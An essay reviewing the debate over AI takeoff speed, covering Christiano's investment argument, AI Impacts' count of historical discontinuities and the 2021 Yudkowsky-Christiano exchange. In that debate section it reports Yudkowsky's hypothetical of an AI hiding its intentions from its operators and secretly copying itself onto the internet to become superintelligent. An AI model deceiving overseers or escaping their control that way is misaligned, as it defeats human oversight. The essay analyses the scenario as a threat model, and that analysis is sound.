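Proponents of a jump need special evidence only if there is independent support for expecting smooth progress. Christiano first argues from history that worse versions usually come before better ones, even where there were weak reasons to expect a jump. He regards nuclear weapons as the biggest exception and gives three reasons for it. Nuclear fuel holds vastly more energy than chemical explosives, with nothing in between, a chain reaction requires a large minimum scale, and success in war is very sensitive to the energy a weapon can deliver. He wrote that he would be fairly persuaded if the arguments about AI were anywhere near as strong as these.

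This is evidence, and Christiano names the kind of argument that would outweigh it. AI Impacts also relies on the rarity of large jumps across technologies. Either record applies to AI only to the extent that AI resembles the technologies in it, and a proponent of a sudden takeoff denies that resemblance.

Investment is better support, because it gives a reason for progress to be smooth. Suppose a project can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train an AI that could merely transform the world, and collect six months of enormous profits. Say the full sum is $10 billion. If the $5 billion system would earn $1 billion a month, it would pay for itself in five months, before the better one appears. With many rivals looking for such opportunities,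 someone should soon take any large gain they can afford to pursue.

In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined an AI that suddenly acquires 10,000 times as much computing power. AI Impacts doubts that such an opportunity would still be available. If extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers should already be using enormous amounts of it by the time AI reached any given level of ability. This is a good argument against a jump that depends on developers having neglected hardware they could have used. An AI might still steal computers that its developers could never have afforded, but then the jump would depend on the theft as well as the returns on hardware.

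But the calculation works only if a $5 billion system worth $1 billion a month can exist. If a system built for half the money does almost nothing useful, no investor profits from it, however strong the competition. So the investment argument still depends on the premise that a slightly worse AI is nearly as useful.

AI Impacts has an ingenious answer to thresholds of this kind, but it defends smooth progress in value for money rather than in performance. Suppose guns now fire bullets at 100 metres per second, and a gun would become a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much on a gun that crossed that threshold. The first one would be far better than its predecessors but also far more expensive, so bullet speed would jump without a jump in value for money. AI Impacts calls this a theoretical argument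 and does not know how well the evidence supports it. Its example is nuclear weapons, which it considers discontinuous in explosive power per unit of mass but not obviously in cost-effectiveness. By the same reasoning, a very expensive AI that suddenly outthought everyone could be a huge discontinuity in ability without being unusually good value for money.

The investment argument for smooth progress also depends on conditions that people can check. Investors have to see the gains coming, several projects have to compete, and the owner of the weaker system has to be willing to sell its services. A developer might forgo the profits and keep working in secret if it fears that launching a product would reveal its methods. Few people were seriously trying to build aeroplanes when the Wright brothers flew, so investment gave little reason to expect smooth progress in flight. If AI research moved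 into a single secret project, someone who expects smoothness because of competition should become less confident, and would be presuming smoothness if their confidence stayed the same.

The essay also assumes some things without arguing for them. In a short summary of it, Christiano responds to the ideas that AI depends on a secret sauce and that understanding is inherently discontinuous only by asking "why?" The question is fair, but the lack of an answer is not evidence for smooth progress. Yudkowsky later complained at length that the whole essay worked this way, which is too harsh, since the point about investment is a real argument. The four-year period in the output test has the least support. Competition encourages developers to take gains early, but it may also encourage them to replace each system within months, before it has doubled output.

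### The first replies

A full reply to the two essays took years. Fourteen months after they appeared, a user of the forum LessWrong asked where the rebuttals were, in *Rebuttal of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?* (2019). The user said that the longer none came, the less likely they thought it was that proponents of a fast takeoff were right. Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that his colleagues still disagreed with Christiano but had been busy with other work. He had relayed some of their first comments in 2018, in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, but warned that they were not a proper response.

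In his comments on the AI Impacts article, Yudkowsky welcomed it for raising the level of the debate. But he found it hard to tell which arguments were attempts to use average rates of technological progress to learn how inputs produce returns, and which were only a choice of reference class and a demand for a heavy burden of proof.

This objection doesn't affect the investment argument, which is about inputs and returns. It applies better to the overall plan of the AI Impacts article, which first asks how likely a large discontinuity is "with no particular knowledge of AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and then requires each argument to overcome that base rate. Starting from a base rate is reasonable, but the choice of reference class can matter more than all the arguments that follow. Suppose one technology in fifty makes a large jump. Evidence must then favour a jump by 49 to 1 just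 to bring the odds to even. If a narrower class fits AI better and one in five of its members makes such a jump, evidence of 4 to 1 is enough. Yudkowsky was right to want a defence of the class before accepting the burden of proof, though a critic who rejects every class has to explain what other starting point to use.

Bensinger also quoted Nate Soares, then the institute's executive director, from a conversation unrelated to these essays. In Soares's experience, people usually used the word "discontinuity" to describe misreadings of his view. He thought AI systems that rewrite themselves would probably gain intelligence in leaps, but he did not consider this the central disagreement. He said that people will build AI in different ways, and that each system's progress will fit some curve fairly well. Some of these curves will be very steep early on, just as the quality of Google's search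 engine rose steeply when it went from not working to working a little. Sometimes a new system will pass all of human knowledge "in an afternoon", shortly after it starts working.

Soares's example was AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Its makers had rebuilt the design of the earlier AlphaGo rather than just training it slightly more, he said, and the new system learned on a much steeper curve. He added that nobody claims this curve contained huge jumps. So for Soares the disagreement was about whether early human-designed AI would improve mainly because existing systems progress along their learning curves or because new systems start on steeper ones.

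Grace answered that she usually used the word to mean one system far outdoing the previous one, which clears up most of the apparent misunderstanding. An AI that surpasses all of human knowledge in an afternoon would far outdo its predecessor, unless the predecessor had nearly done the same. So although Soares rejected the word, he was predicting what Grace meant by it.

Steep learning curves are not enough for that prediction. Suppose that the best existing AI scores 60 on some index and that the best score has been rising by one point a month. A redesigned system starts at zero and gains ten points a day, so it overtakes the old one within a week. If it levels off at 62, it has delivered two months of ordinary progress, whereas levelling off at 180 would mean ten years of progress at once. Soares therefore needs the first successful version of a new design to end up far above everything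 before it, which fast learning does not establish. Christiano would reply that someone should have trained a weaker version of the same design six months earlier and reached, say, 110. AlphaZero is at most one example of such a jump, and AI Impacts had not checked whether it was a discontinuity, or whether anyone had previously put much effort into building one system to play many games.

Soares was partly just rejecting the default of smooth progress. If new designs start their own curves, a forecaster has little reason to extend the curve of existing designs. Someone could accept this without expecting the new designs to do better or worse than the trend. But Soares also predicted that new systems will sometimes surpass human knowledge in an afternoon. He based this prediction of jumps on a mechanism, not on how often technologies jump. He gave no probability or date, and named no measure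 on which Christiano could have bet against him.

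## 2018 to 2020: defining and counting discontinuities

Anyone who says that technologies rarely jump needs a rule for recognizing a jump and a list of cases to apply it to. AI Impacts had such a rule when it published its 2018 article, but it had verified only about five jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. By April 2020 it had examined dozens of historical trends, and jumps looked less rare than it had supposed.

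### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump as the number of years the gain would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the time since the previous record. If a metric has been rising by 2 points a year, a sudden gain of 40 points represents 20 years of progress, and it counts as a 15-year jump if the previous record was five years old. The group ignores jumps of less than 10 years, calls those of 10 to 100 years moderate and calls those over 100 years large. A jump is "robust" if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside it.

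The number of years of progress a step represents depends on the shape of the earlier trend. Suppose the metric started at 10 and reached 100 after 45 years. A straight line between those values rises by 2 points a year, while an exponential curve grows by about 5.25 percent a year. A step from 100 to 140 equals 20 years of progress on the straight line but only 6.6 on the exponential, which is too little to count. A larger step, from 100 to 1,000, equals 450 years on the line and 45 on the exponential. The data between the endpoints will often show which curve fits better. When they don't, AI Impacts leans towards the exponential, and it rarely looks for any other shape.

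Fitting a third shape, a hyperbola, can change the result a great deal. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, puts it about 400 years ahead of the trend, using the largest British warships as a stand-in for ships in general. But the size of those warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early, and no ship launched in 1858 could have been much earlier, however large it was.

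This limits what the measure can detect in a takeoff. If AI ability has just doubled in four months, and an observer expects each doubling to take half as long as the last, the projected curve reaches every level within the next four months. No advance could then arrive more than four months early, even if an AI went from mediocre to superhuman overnight. Someone who expects hyperbolic growth has in effect ruled out large discontinuities before looking at any data.

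AI Impacts also leaves out metrics that start from zero. The first Xootr scooter raised the number of Xootr scooters from none to one, which would count as infinitely many years of progress in a day, but that metric doesn't matter. One objection is that the first general AI could start high on a metric that does. AI Impacts replied in 2018 that an important new ability would also show up in some broader metric with a longer history, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic supports this. There was no earlier record for non-stop flights, but the flight was far ahead of the long record for crossings of any kind.

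### Thirty-eight trends

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies or trends that might have jumped, from questions on Facebook and Quora, a bounty on its website, and image searches for abrupt graphs. It kept those it could find data for and investigated 38 trends in about 21 areas. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group was still updating in April 2020, reports that 20 of the trends contained at least one jump of ten years or more. There were 88 such jumps, from 63 events, but only ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust.

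| Event | Metric | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
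| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

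The list includes some odd cases, in which a metric jumped because somebody suddenly cared about it or because somebody ambitious overspent on it. The steamship *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years. The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a letter of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The Paris Gun may have been feasible for some time before anybody wanted a weapon that sacrificed accuracy and payload for range.

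The totals fit this impression. Sixteen of the 38 trends tracked product features that are desirable but aren't the product's main purpose, such as the size of ships. These trends had 73 of the 88 jumps, including 32 of the 39 large ones. Six trends were closer to what a product is for, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day, and they had only two jumps in total, neither large. This is some support for Christiano's argument from investment, since people work hardest on what they most want. But the sample is small, and Grace notes that the metrics closest to overall value were also the hardest to measure, so the group may have missed jumps in them.

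Two of the ten cases are more useful for thinking about AI, and one of them is the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed that record-breaking ocean liners reached in 1909. If it had had the range, it would have crossed the Atlantic only about six years ahead of the trend. Aeroplanes then got faster for 16 years without affecting the record, because none could fly far enough. The first one that could crossed about four times as fast as the fastest liner. The record jumped even though speed and range had both been improving gradually.

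The ballistic missile is a purer example. It is unpowered for most of its flight, so it can cross an ocean only if it reaches a high enough speed before its engines cut out. Grace roughly calculates that this takes about 7,000 knots, while the fastest military aircraft on the group's list of transatlantic records flew at 288. Any missile that could cross therefore had to beat the record by centuries of progress at the previous rate. Grace points out that someone who followed rocket speeds as well as aircraft speeds could have predicted this jump.

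Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. By Grace's quick count, the rate changed sharply at some point in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before. If the pattern is real, a forecaster who sees one jump in AI should expect faster progress afterwards, not just the old rate continuing from a higher level.

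### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the case that both sides of the AI debate cite most. An explosive's power is usually measured by the weight of TNT needed to match one unit of its weight. On this scale, chemical explosives went from about 0.5 to about 2 in a thousand years, and in 1945 the Fat Man bomb reached around 4,500. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at roughly 7,000 years of progress on an exponential trend and more than 3,000 on the alternatives the group tried, so the choice of curve hardly matters in this case.

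But the result depends heavily on the metric. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920. The same explosive energy from a 1946 atomic bomb cost about $16,800 counting only the cost of making one more bomb, or $111,000 with the cost of the whole Manhattan Project spread over the nine bombs built by then. The comparison somewhat favors TNT, because its price covers only the explosive and not the rest of the bomb. Even so, AI Impacts found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar, let alone a sudden one.

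Christiano's *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* (2018) compares the cost of killing people with nuclear weapons to the cost of killing them by firebombing. It estimates that the bombs made during the war were roughly cost-competitive with firebombing, including development costs, and that by 1950 they were ten times cheaper. By these estimates, explosive power jumped in a day, but cost-effectiveness took several years to make a similar jump. One commenter thought cost was the wrong measure and proposed the time needed to destroy a target, because a single bomber could now do to a city what had previously taken a whole campaign. The change looks abrupt on that measure.

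AI Impacts attributes the jump mainly to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, and less to the chain reaction in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile example. Christiano adds that the chain reaction makes it hard to build a weaker but cheaper nuclear weapon, so no slightly worse atomic bomb came first. A similar claim about AI would require both a large gap in ability between two kinds of design and a reason why nobody could build anything useful in between, and self-improvement alone provides neither.

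Christiano writes of nuclear weapons that the case for continuous progress "isn't making a strong prediction about this case". That is fair, but the arguments for expecting a nuclear jump appeared very late. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* notes that a few years before the first bombs, even most physicists did not think them possible. A sceptic in 1930 who wanted a good mechanism before believing in a sudden leap in explosives would have found none, and would have been wrong within fifteen years. The same sceptic would have been right about most other technologies. So the lack of a convincing mechanism is evidence against a jump in AI, but it is weaker evidence when people understand the technology as poorly as they understood the nucleus in 1930.

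### The 2018 verdict on AI

In 2018 AI Impacts reviewed eleven arguments that AI progress is unusually likely to jump. It concluded that no argument it had seen raised the chance of a jump above "the extremely low base rate for all technologies", but it called the question open.

Some of AI Impacts' replies appeal to the base rate again. One argument for a jump is that intelligence may rest on a single simple algorithm, so whoever finds it will gain a great deal at once. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things and jumps are still rare. Another argument is that once one advanced AI exists, its owner can run thousands of copies. AI Impacts replies that the same is true of all software, which would jump constantly if copying were enough, and that the copies normally replace a slightly worse program that was already everywhere.

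This reasoning is sound as long as jumps are rare, because a common feature must then seldom cause them. But the base rate is then both the starting point and part of the answer to arguments for moving away from it, so an error in it counts more than once. The group did revise the base rate after the study, when Grace wrote that large discontinuities were "more common than I thought previously (though still not that common)".

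The new cases could strengthen the argument from uneven skills more than any other. To replace a human driver, a car must be good enough at everything that driving requires. By the time it manages its weakest skill, it may be far better than people at some of the others, such as noticing bicycles, and those abilities will appear on the road all at once. In 2018 AI Impacts considered this argument answered unless it had overlooked a pattern of such jumps elsewhere. The transatlantic aeroplane fits the pattern closely, because aeroplanes were already fast before they had the range to cross the ocean. Grace asked in 2020 whether such jumps are common, and left the question open.

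The examples of aeroplanes and rockets are too few to establish a general rule, and the group's other reply is still persuasive. People can often use a machine's strong skills before its weak ones are ready, as drivers already do with computer navigation. But this doesn't work for every skill. A computer's fast reactions, for example, are of little use while a person is steering. The relevant question for AI is which of its abilities people can already use separately and which must wait for a missing one, and neither a base rate nor a trend line can settle it.

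### From a base rate to a forecast

AI Impacts warns that its figures are at most a loose upper bound, because it went looking for jumps. This bias is probably large. Nuño Sempere tried to avoid it in *A prior for technological discontinuities* (Sempere, 2020) by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had no interest in the question. Sempere read about each one and judged that 19 had shown a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the discontinuities seemed big. Sempere guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' tests for large and robust jumps, which gives 4 technologies in 50, or 8 percent, compared with 32 percent of AI Impacts' own trends.

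The guess of one third was fairly close. An AI Impacts researcher replied that the group had already investigated seven of the technologies that Sempere considered plausible cases of a big jump, and had found large, robust jumps in three. Applying that share to the twelve gives about 10 percent. However, all these figures rest on one person's quick reading. The AI Impacts researcher also noted that a broad field such as robotics is more likely than a narrow one to contain a jump somewhere, because it includes many technologies.

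On average, each trend in the AI Impacts study had a 0.1 percent chance per year of a large, robust discontinuity, or about 1 percent over a decade and 3 percent over thirty years. But a prediction that "something in AI will jump" covers many metrics. If there were 38 independent metrics, each with this rate, the chance that at least one would jump within thirty years would be 1 − 0.999¹¹⁴⁰, or about 68 percent. The real figure would be lower, since related metrics tend to jump together and AI Impacts selected its trends for jumps. Most of those jumps would also be harmless. A sudden improvement in diagnosing one cancer, for example, would not start a takeoff. The low rate is therefore strong evidence against a prediction that one named metric will jump next year, but hardly any evidence against the much less informative prediction that some metric will jump in the next few decades.

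Even for a single metric, a yearly rate may be the wrong measure, because takeoff concerns how AI will pass certain levels of ability, whenever that happens. A large jump passes many levels at once, so jumps can be rare in time and still account for much of the progress. On average, large robust discontinuities accounted for 14 percent of the total progress in a trend, and Grace reads this as the chance that any given level was reached in such a jump. That makes 14 percent a more relevant starting point than 0.1 percent for estimating whether AI will pass the human level at research in one leap, though it too is inflated by the selection of trends. AI Impacts' phrase "extremely low" fits the yearly figure much better than the 14 percent.

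It is less clear whether the base rate for technologies such as ships and bridges applies to AI. Neither of the two AI trends in the study contained a ten-year jump. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a trend that covered two years. In chess, progress was so smooth that a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out on the graph. This is mild evidence that AI is no more prone to jumps than other technologies. But people designed these systems, and Sempere notes that the base rate may apply only while humans do the research. Proponents of recursive self-improvement expect the process to change when AI takes over that research.

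Measuring discontinuities in years of progress also makes them rare in any fast-moving field. If a metric doubles every year, a hundred-year discontinuity requires an improvement by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, in one step. A commenter on Sempere's post worked out a more realistic case, in which a secret government project finishes an AI that cost about $1 trillion, while ordinary projects cost about $100 million. At the pace at which AI training had been growing, this ten-thousandfold jump would have amounted to slightly less than four years of progress. The commenter meant to show that a large discontinuity in investment was unlikely, but the calculation also shows that a ten-thousandfold jump in spending would be too small to appear in AI Impacts' count.

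Sempere started from a base rate of roughly 10 percent and eventually put the chance of a large, robust discontinuity in AI at about 30 percent. Sempere says the adjustment was not principled and drew on general forecasting experience and the possibility that the language model GPT-3 had already been a jump. This is literally a prior about jumps, with a number and a reference class, but nobody else can check the adjustment made to it.

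### Continuity as agreement with a forecast

While AI Impacts was counting discontinuities, other writers tied the definition of continuity more closely to forecasting. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (Barnett, 2019) defines a continuous takeoff as one that roughly matches extrapolation, and restates this as one in which no project ever jumps far ahead of all earlier ones. The two definitions can conflict, because an observer who extrapolates a steep enough curve might expect the jump, as someone following rockets in the 1950s could have.

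Sammy Martin's 2020 definition of a discontinuity requires a switch to a new mode of growth, and it covers sudden changes of pace as well as jumps in ability. Martin acknowledges that the choice of scale matters. World output over the last 10,000 years fits a single hyperbolic curve and is continuous by that standard, but on a scale of millennia the industrial revolution was sudden. *More on disambiguating “discontinuity”* (2020) also counts both sharp jumps and sharp changes in the curve as discontinuities.

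Whether a definition includes changes of pace affects which events count as discontinuities. The land speed record had been rising by 1.8 miles an hour each year, but when jet-propelled cars arrived it began rising by 164. On a natural reading, Martin's definition would count this as a discontinuity. AI Impacts found no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate when it compared each record with a straight line through all the earlier ones, but found four when it divided the history into several lines. It generally accepts a faster trend after two jumps in a row, and further advances at the new pace then no longer count as discontinuities. A takeoff that ran at the new pace for decades would therefore be discontinuous only for its first two records.

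On all these definitions, whether an event counts as a discontinuity depends on whose trend line it is compared with. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years early on one trend line and about 12 on another. The missile broke the record for crossing the Atlantic, but it was on schedule for anyone following rockets. A commenter on Sempere's post complained that with enough hindsight and enough variables, researchers can make almost anything look continuous, and suggested asking instead whether a change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it. Shipbuilding may have progressed smoothly in Europe, for example, but the change was sudden for the Aztecs.

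The discussion of GPT-3 under the same post is an example from AI. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The largest earlier language model had 17 billion and was about four months old, so GPT-3 might have broken the trend in size. But how well it predicted text seemed to continue a trend that OpenAI had been following deliberately. Another commenter pointed out that GPT-3 could be on trend in predicting text and still be a jump in reasoning or in writing code, and that a jump in any strategically important ability would matter. That is true, but each ability added to the list makes the claim of a jump harder to refute.

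A claim that AI progress will be discontinuous is a definite prediction only if it includes which metric will jump, roughly when, and how far above which trend line. Claims of continuous progress need the same details, because otherwise their defenders can look for a smooth metric after the event, as they can with the price of atomic explosives. Barnett gives a modest example of a specific prediction. In 2014 one kind of image-generating network produced crude black-and-white faces, and by late 2018 its successors produced nearly photographic ones. Barnett expected video to follow the same path, from short, low-resolution clips to high definition, and wrote that high-definition video from such a network in late 2019 would be unusual. Because he specified a technology, a date and a level of quality, anyone who expected a jump could have bet against his prediction.

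## 2021: the Yudkowsky-Christiano debate

On 14 September 2021, more than three years after Christiano published *Takeoff speeds*, Yudkowsky read through the essay in a Discord chat, typing his objections as he went. Christiano joined him that evening to argue about them, and the discussion went on into early October. Bensinger, Soares, the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Carl Shulman, and several others took part, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published the transcripts. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything to do with AI in the next few years, and he and Yudkowsky spent hours looking for something to bet on.

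### Whose default?

Yudkowsky thought that Christiano repeatedly assumed smooth progress in the essay, showed that some argument for a jump could fail, and then returned to smooth progress as if he had given a reason for it. His main example was Christiano's treatment of the comparison with chimpanzees. As he read it, Christiano argues that effort and results might be related differently for AI because developers will not be doing what evolution did, and then assumes that the relation will be smooth. Yudkowsky called this "an argument from ignorance". He asked what readers would make of an essay that took fast takeoff as the default and listed ways in which the arguments for a slow one might be wrong.

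The mirror-image essay would be harder to write than he suggests, because its author would need something to match the investment argument and the record of other technologies. But both depend on the premise that a slightly worse AI would be nearly as useful, and Yudkowsky attacked that premise. He said that no company with 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas reached a tenth of Amazon's value, and that no currency launched a year before Bitcoin with all but one of its ideas handled a tenth as many transactions.

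He also argued that a small difference in ability can completely change what an AI does. Suppose an AI wants to act against its operators and can hide 95 percent of what its actions mean. If it expects them to notice the rest, it will do nothing and appear harmless. An AI that is slightly better at concealment and can hide everything may act at once, and its operators would go from seeing no trouble to facing a disaster.

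Yudkowsky sketched one scenario in which a laboratory uses an AI to help build smaller AIs, then lets the next version work on itself. The staff get excited and give it ten times the computing power. The result is general enough to realize that it should hide its abilities, so it builds a secret copy of itself elsewhere on the internet, and the copy becomes superintelligent. Yudkowsky offered this as a model that nobody had ruled out, not as a forecast. In it, a precursor has 95 percent of the code but far less than 95 percent of the effect. He complained that people tend to treat such sketches as the foundation of his whole view.

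One such model refutes the claim that small technical steps must have small effects, but Christiano had claimed only that they usually do. To answer him, Yudkowsky had to show either that exceptions are common or that AI is likely to be one, and a merely possible scenario does not establish either.

Christiano complained in turn that Yudkowsky's view seemed to permit everything. Someone who says "who knows, could be anything" should be surprised each time progress is ordinary. Suppose one forecaster gives ordinary progress an 80 percent chance each year, while another gives it 20 percent because it is one of five outcomes they consider equally likely. Each ordinary year multiplies the odds in favour of the first forecaster by 4, and five in a row multiply them by 1,024.

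But Yudkowsky did not spread his belief this way. He said he would not necessarily predict a break in a benchmark that already had a two-year trend, and that on most near-term questions he would start from the same forecast as any good forecaster. On those questions he would therefore score the same as Christiano, whether progress was ordinary or surprising. If both give ordinary progress 80 percent, for example, both give a surprise 20 percent.

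Bensinger objected to any use of other technologies to forecast AI. He gave the example of someone in 1800 who learns that new physics will one day make it possible to destroy a city with one bomb. To estimate the bomb's power, he said, that person should think about physics and pay little attention to how much difference the first steam engine made. Similarly, he argued, the effects of the first AI that can do science depend on how scientific reasoning works, and people already know that human reasoning took over the world. He compared anyone who still worries about the base rate for technologies in general to a bookshop customer who doubts the shop will have the right book because most shops don't sell books.

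Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, defended relying on the base rate. He argued that if discoveries in dozens of fields rarely have large immediate effects, there is probably some reason, even if nobody knows what it is, and that reason may apply to AI too. He would start at about 5 percent for a sudden, enormous effect and raise that estimate a lot if he learned something about AI comparable to "totally new physics", but so far he had seen nothing like that. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, added that many startups tell a plausible story about revolutionizing their industry, and their success also depends on facts about some technical domain. He did not see how he could give Bensinger's scenario more than 5 percent on those grounds without giving all those startups as much.

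Bensinger is right that specific knowledge should outweigh a base rate, but only where someone has that knowledge. The main evidence he and Yudkowsky had was the human case, which Christiano interpreted differently.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Nobody in the debate denied that a modest biological change had enormous consequences. Christiano's explanation was that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction rather than usefulness, and abilities outside that target can change very fast. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales jump from almost nothing to millions, but only because the company had neglected something obvious. AI developers want useful systems from the start, so they should collect the gains as they become available.

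Yudkowsky replied that this explains why evolution did not select for usefulness in chimpanzees, but does not change what we can learn from the general intelligence it produced by accident in humans. Natural selection works by adding a limited number of genes. It shaped human brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, yet the same brains could also design nuclear plants, which requires physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else that our ancestors never practised. He concluded that some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like mind must make it far more general, and that an AI developer might find a similar change, whatever evolution was selecting for.

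These arguments are compatible. Christiano's gives a reason to expect developers to find useful intermediate systems that evolution passed over, and Yudkowsky's shows that a great deal of generality can arrive at once. Neither establishes how useful the intermediates would be. As Yudkowsky pointed out, the human line had some intermediates. *Homo erectus*, a slightly worse human, lived for well over a million years and never came near a tenth of modern humans' effect on the planet.

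Much then depends on what changed between chimpanzees and humans. Cotra asked Yudkowsky how his forecast would change if human brains were mostly just bigger. He said that would be a very different world, in which intelligence was less dangerous by default. Christiano thought that size, or further changes of a kind already under way among primates, explained most of the difference. He noted that brains had been growing at an accelerating rate in both primates and birds. Chimpanzees were already exceptionally clever animals, and he thought it would be an odd coincidence if what sets humans apart had nothing to do with what sets chimpanzees apart. He also extended the relation between brain size and intelligence among humans down to chimpanzee size. This gave a difference of about four standard deviations, equivalent to an IQ of 40, which seemed to him in roughly the right range. Yudkowsky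 thought this was plainly wrong, because people with an IQ of 40 have mostly suffered some kind of damage and are not scaled-down versions of other people.

Yudkowsky's counterexample was the elephant, whose brain weighs three or four times as much as a human's. If a bigger brain were enough, large animals should have become intelligent first, since the extra brain would use a smaller share of their energy. Christiano answered that elephants use their brains to run large bodies and probably have far fewer connections between neurons. Yudkowsky asked why evolution had not added the connections. Christiano pointed to birds, which are very intelligent for the size of their brains. Primates would benefit from equally efficient brains but don't have them, he argued, so an improvement can be useful even if evolution has not made it. Christiano thought elephants might well have become much smarter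 within tens of millions of years if primates had not done so first.

Cotra pointed out that the elephants and dinosaurs suggest important improvements in brain design somewhere between dinosaurs and humans, but not necessarily a major one between chimpanzees and humans, which was the claim under discussion. Yudkowsky agreed that his model did not require such a step in the same way, though he still expected many smaller changes to brain circuitry. This concession is significant because, if the improvements accumulated over tens of millions of years and only their effects came suddenly, the human case is evidence of a threshold in impact, but weaker evidence that ability itself jumps.

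Christiano accepted that human culture and technology had taken off, but argued that they did so at the first opportunity. Humans needed perhaps a few hundred thousand years, about as long as evolution needs to appreciably improve a species' intelligence. If the process had been slower, a smarter successor would have overtaken us, and if it had been faster, a less intelligent ancestor would have done it first. He was less sure of this than of the parallel argument about AI, because evolution was not selecting for a takeoff. In the AI case, he argued that AI research done by AI should overtake research done by humans when the two are about equally fast. If AI capability had been doubling every year under human researchers, the next doublings might take six months and then three, but the doubling time would not drop straight from a year to ten seconds.

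They made this more precise by asking how long a given AI would need, working alone, to improve itself to superintelligence. Both accepted that an AI able to do it in two years would come before one able to do it in two hours. They disagreed about whether the gap between the two would be more than two years, which would give the slower AI time to finish. Christiano guessed that the time needed halves about once a year. Going from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so at that rate the slower AI would have a 13-year start. For the faster AI to finish first, the time needed would have to halve about every eight weeks.

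Yudkowsky did not think there was such a curve to extend. He expected that GPT-3 would never improve itself to superintelligence, even with a billion times as long to think. In Cotra's summary, Yudkowsky expected the time an AI would need to do this to drop from infinity to a fairly small number, while Christiano expected it to drop to a large number and then keep falling. But a threshold alone does not imply a short time. Growth just above the threshold can be very slow, as with the neutrons in Yudkowsky's reactor example, so his view also requires AI to pass well beyond the threshold quickly. The hominid record cannot settle whether it will, because evolution moved far too slowly to show what a development team could do in a year.

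### AlphaGo

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, in March 2016. Yudkowsky regarded it as a clear case of a small technical advance with a large effect. He said AlphaGo contained little that was new to AI but broke the trend in Go. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was greatly overestimating the size of the break, and worked through the numbers.

Go players measure gaps in strength in handicap stones, the extra moves a weaker player receives at the start. By Christiano's reading of a graph drawn before AlphaGo, Go programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980, and the best ones in 2012 played like strong amateurs. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 was four or five stones stronger than those programs, and one of those stones came from using more computing power during play. The old rate would have produced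 almost exactly this improvement. The next versions gained much more. By DeepMind's figures, AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games and appeared in 2017, was about eight stones stronger than the version that had beaten Fan Hui.

Christiano first estimated that this left AlphaGo Zero five or six years ahead of schedule. He then recalculated using Elo ratings, which predict how often one player beats another. AlphaGo Zero stood about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, and the earlier rate was about 200 points a year, so it represented 16 years of progress in five, a lead of 11 years. He subtracted at least two years for faster hardware and some more because games between versions of one program exaggerate their differences. After some hesitation, he settled on about ten years and conceded that this was a lot more than five. Ten years is also the smallest jump that AI Impacts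 counts, though here it was spread over several versions.

Yudkowsky distrusted measuring progress in stones, because someone looking back can usually find a unit that makes events look predictable. Christiano pointed out that the graph dated from 2014. Going by his own sense of the game, Yudkowsky thought that moving from strong amateur to top professional in four years was an enormous leap. He also asked who had seen it coming. Forecasters with excellent records had given AlphaGo about a 20 percent chance of beating Lee, and Yudkowsky had not disagreed with them. Christiano said an earlier paper on neural networks for Go had made the result quite easy to foresee. When Yudkowsky asked whether he had said so at the time, Christiano offered to search his old forum comments.

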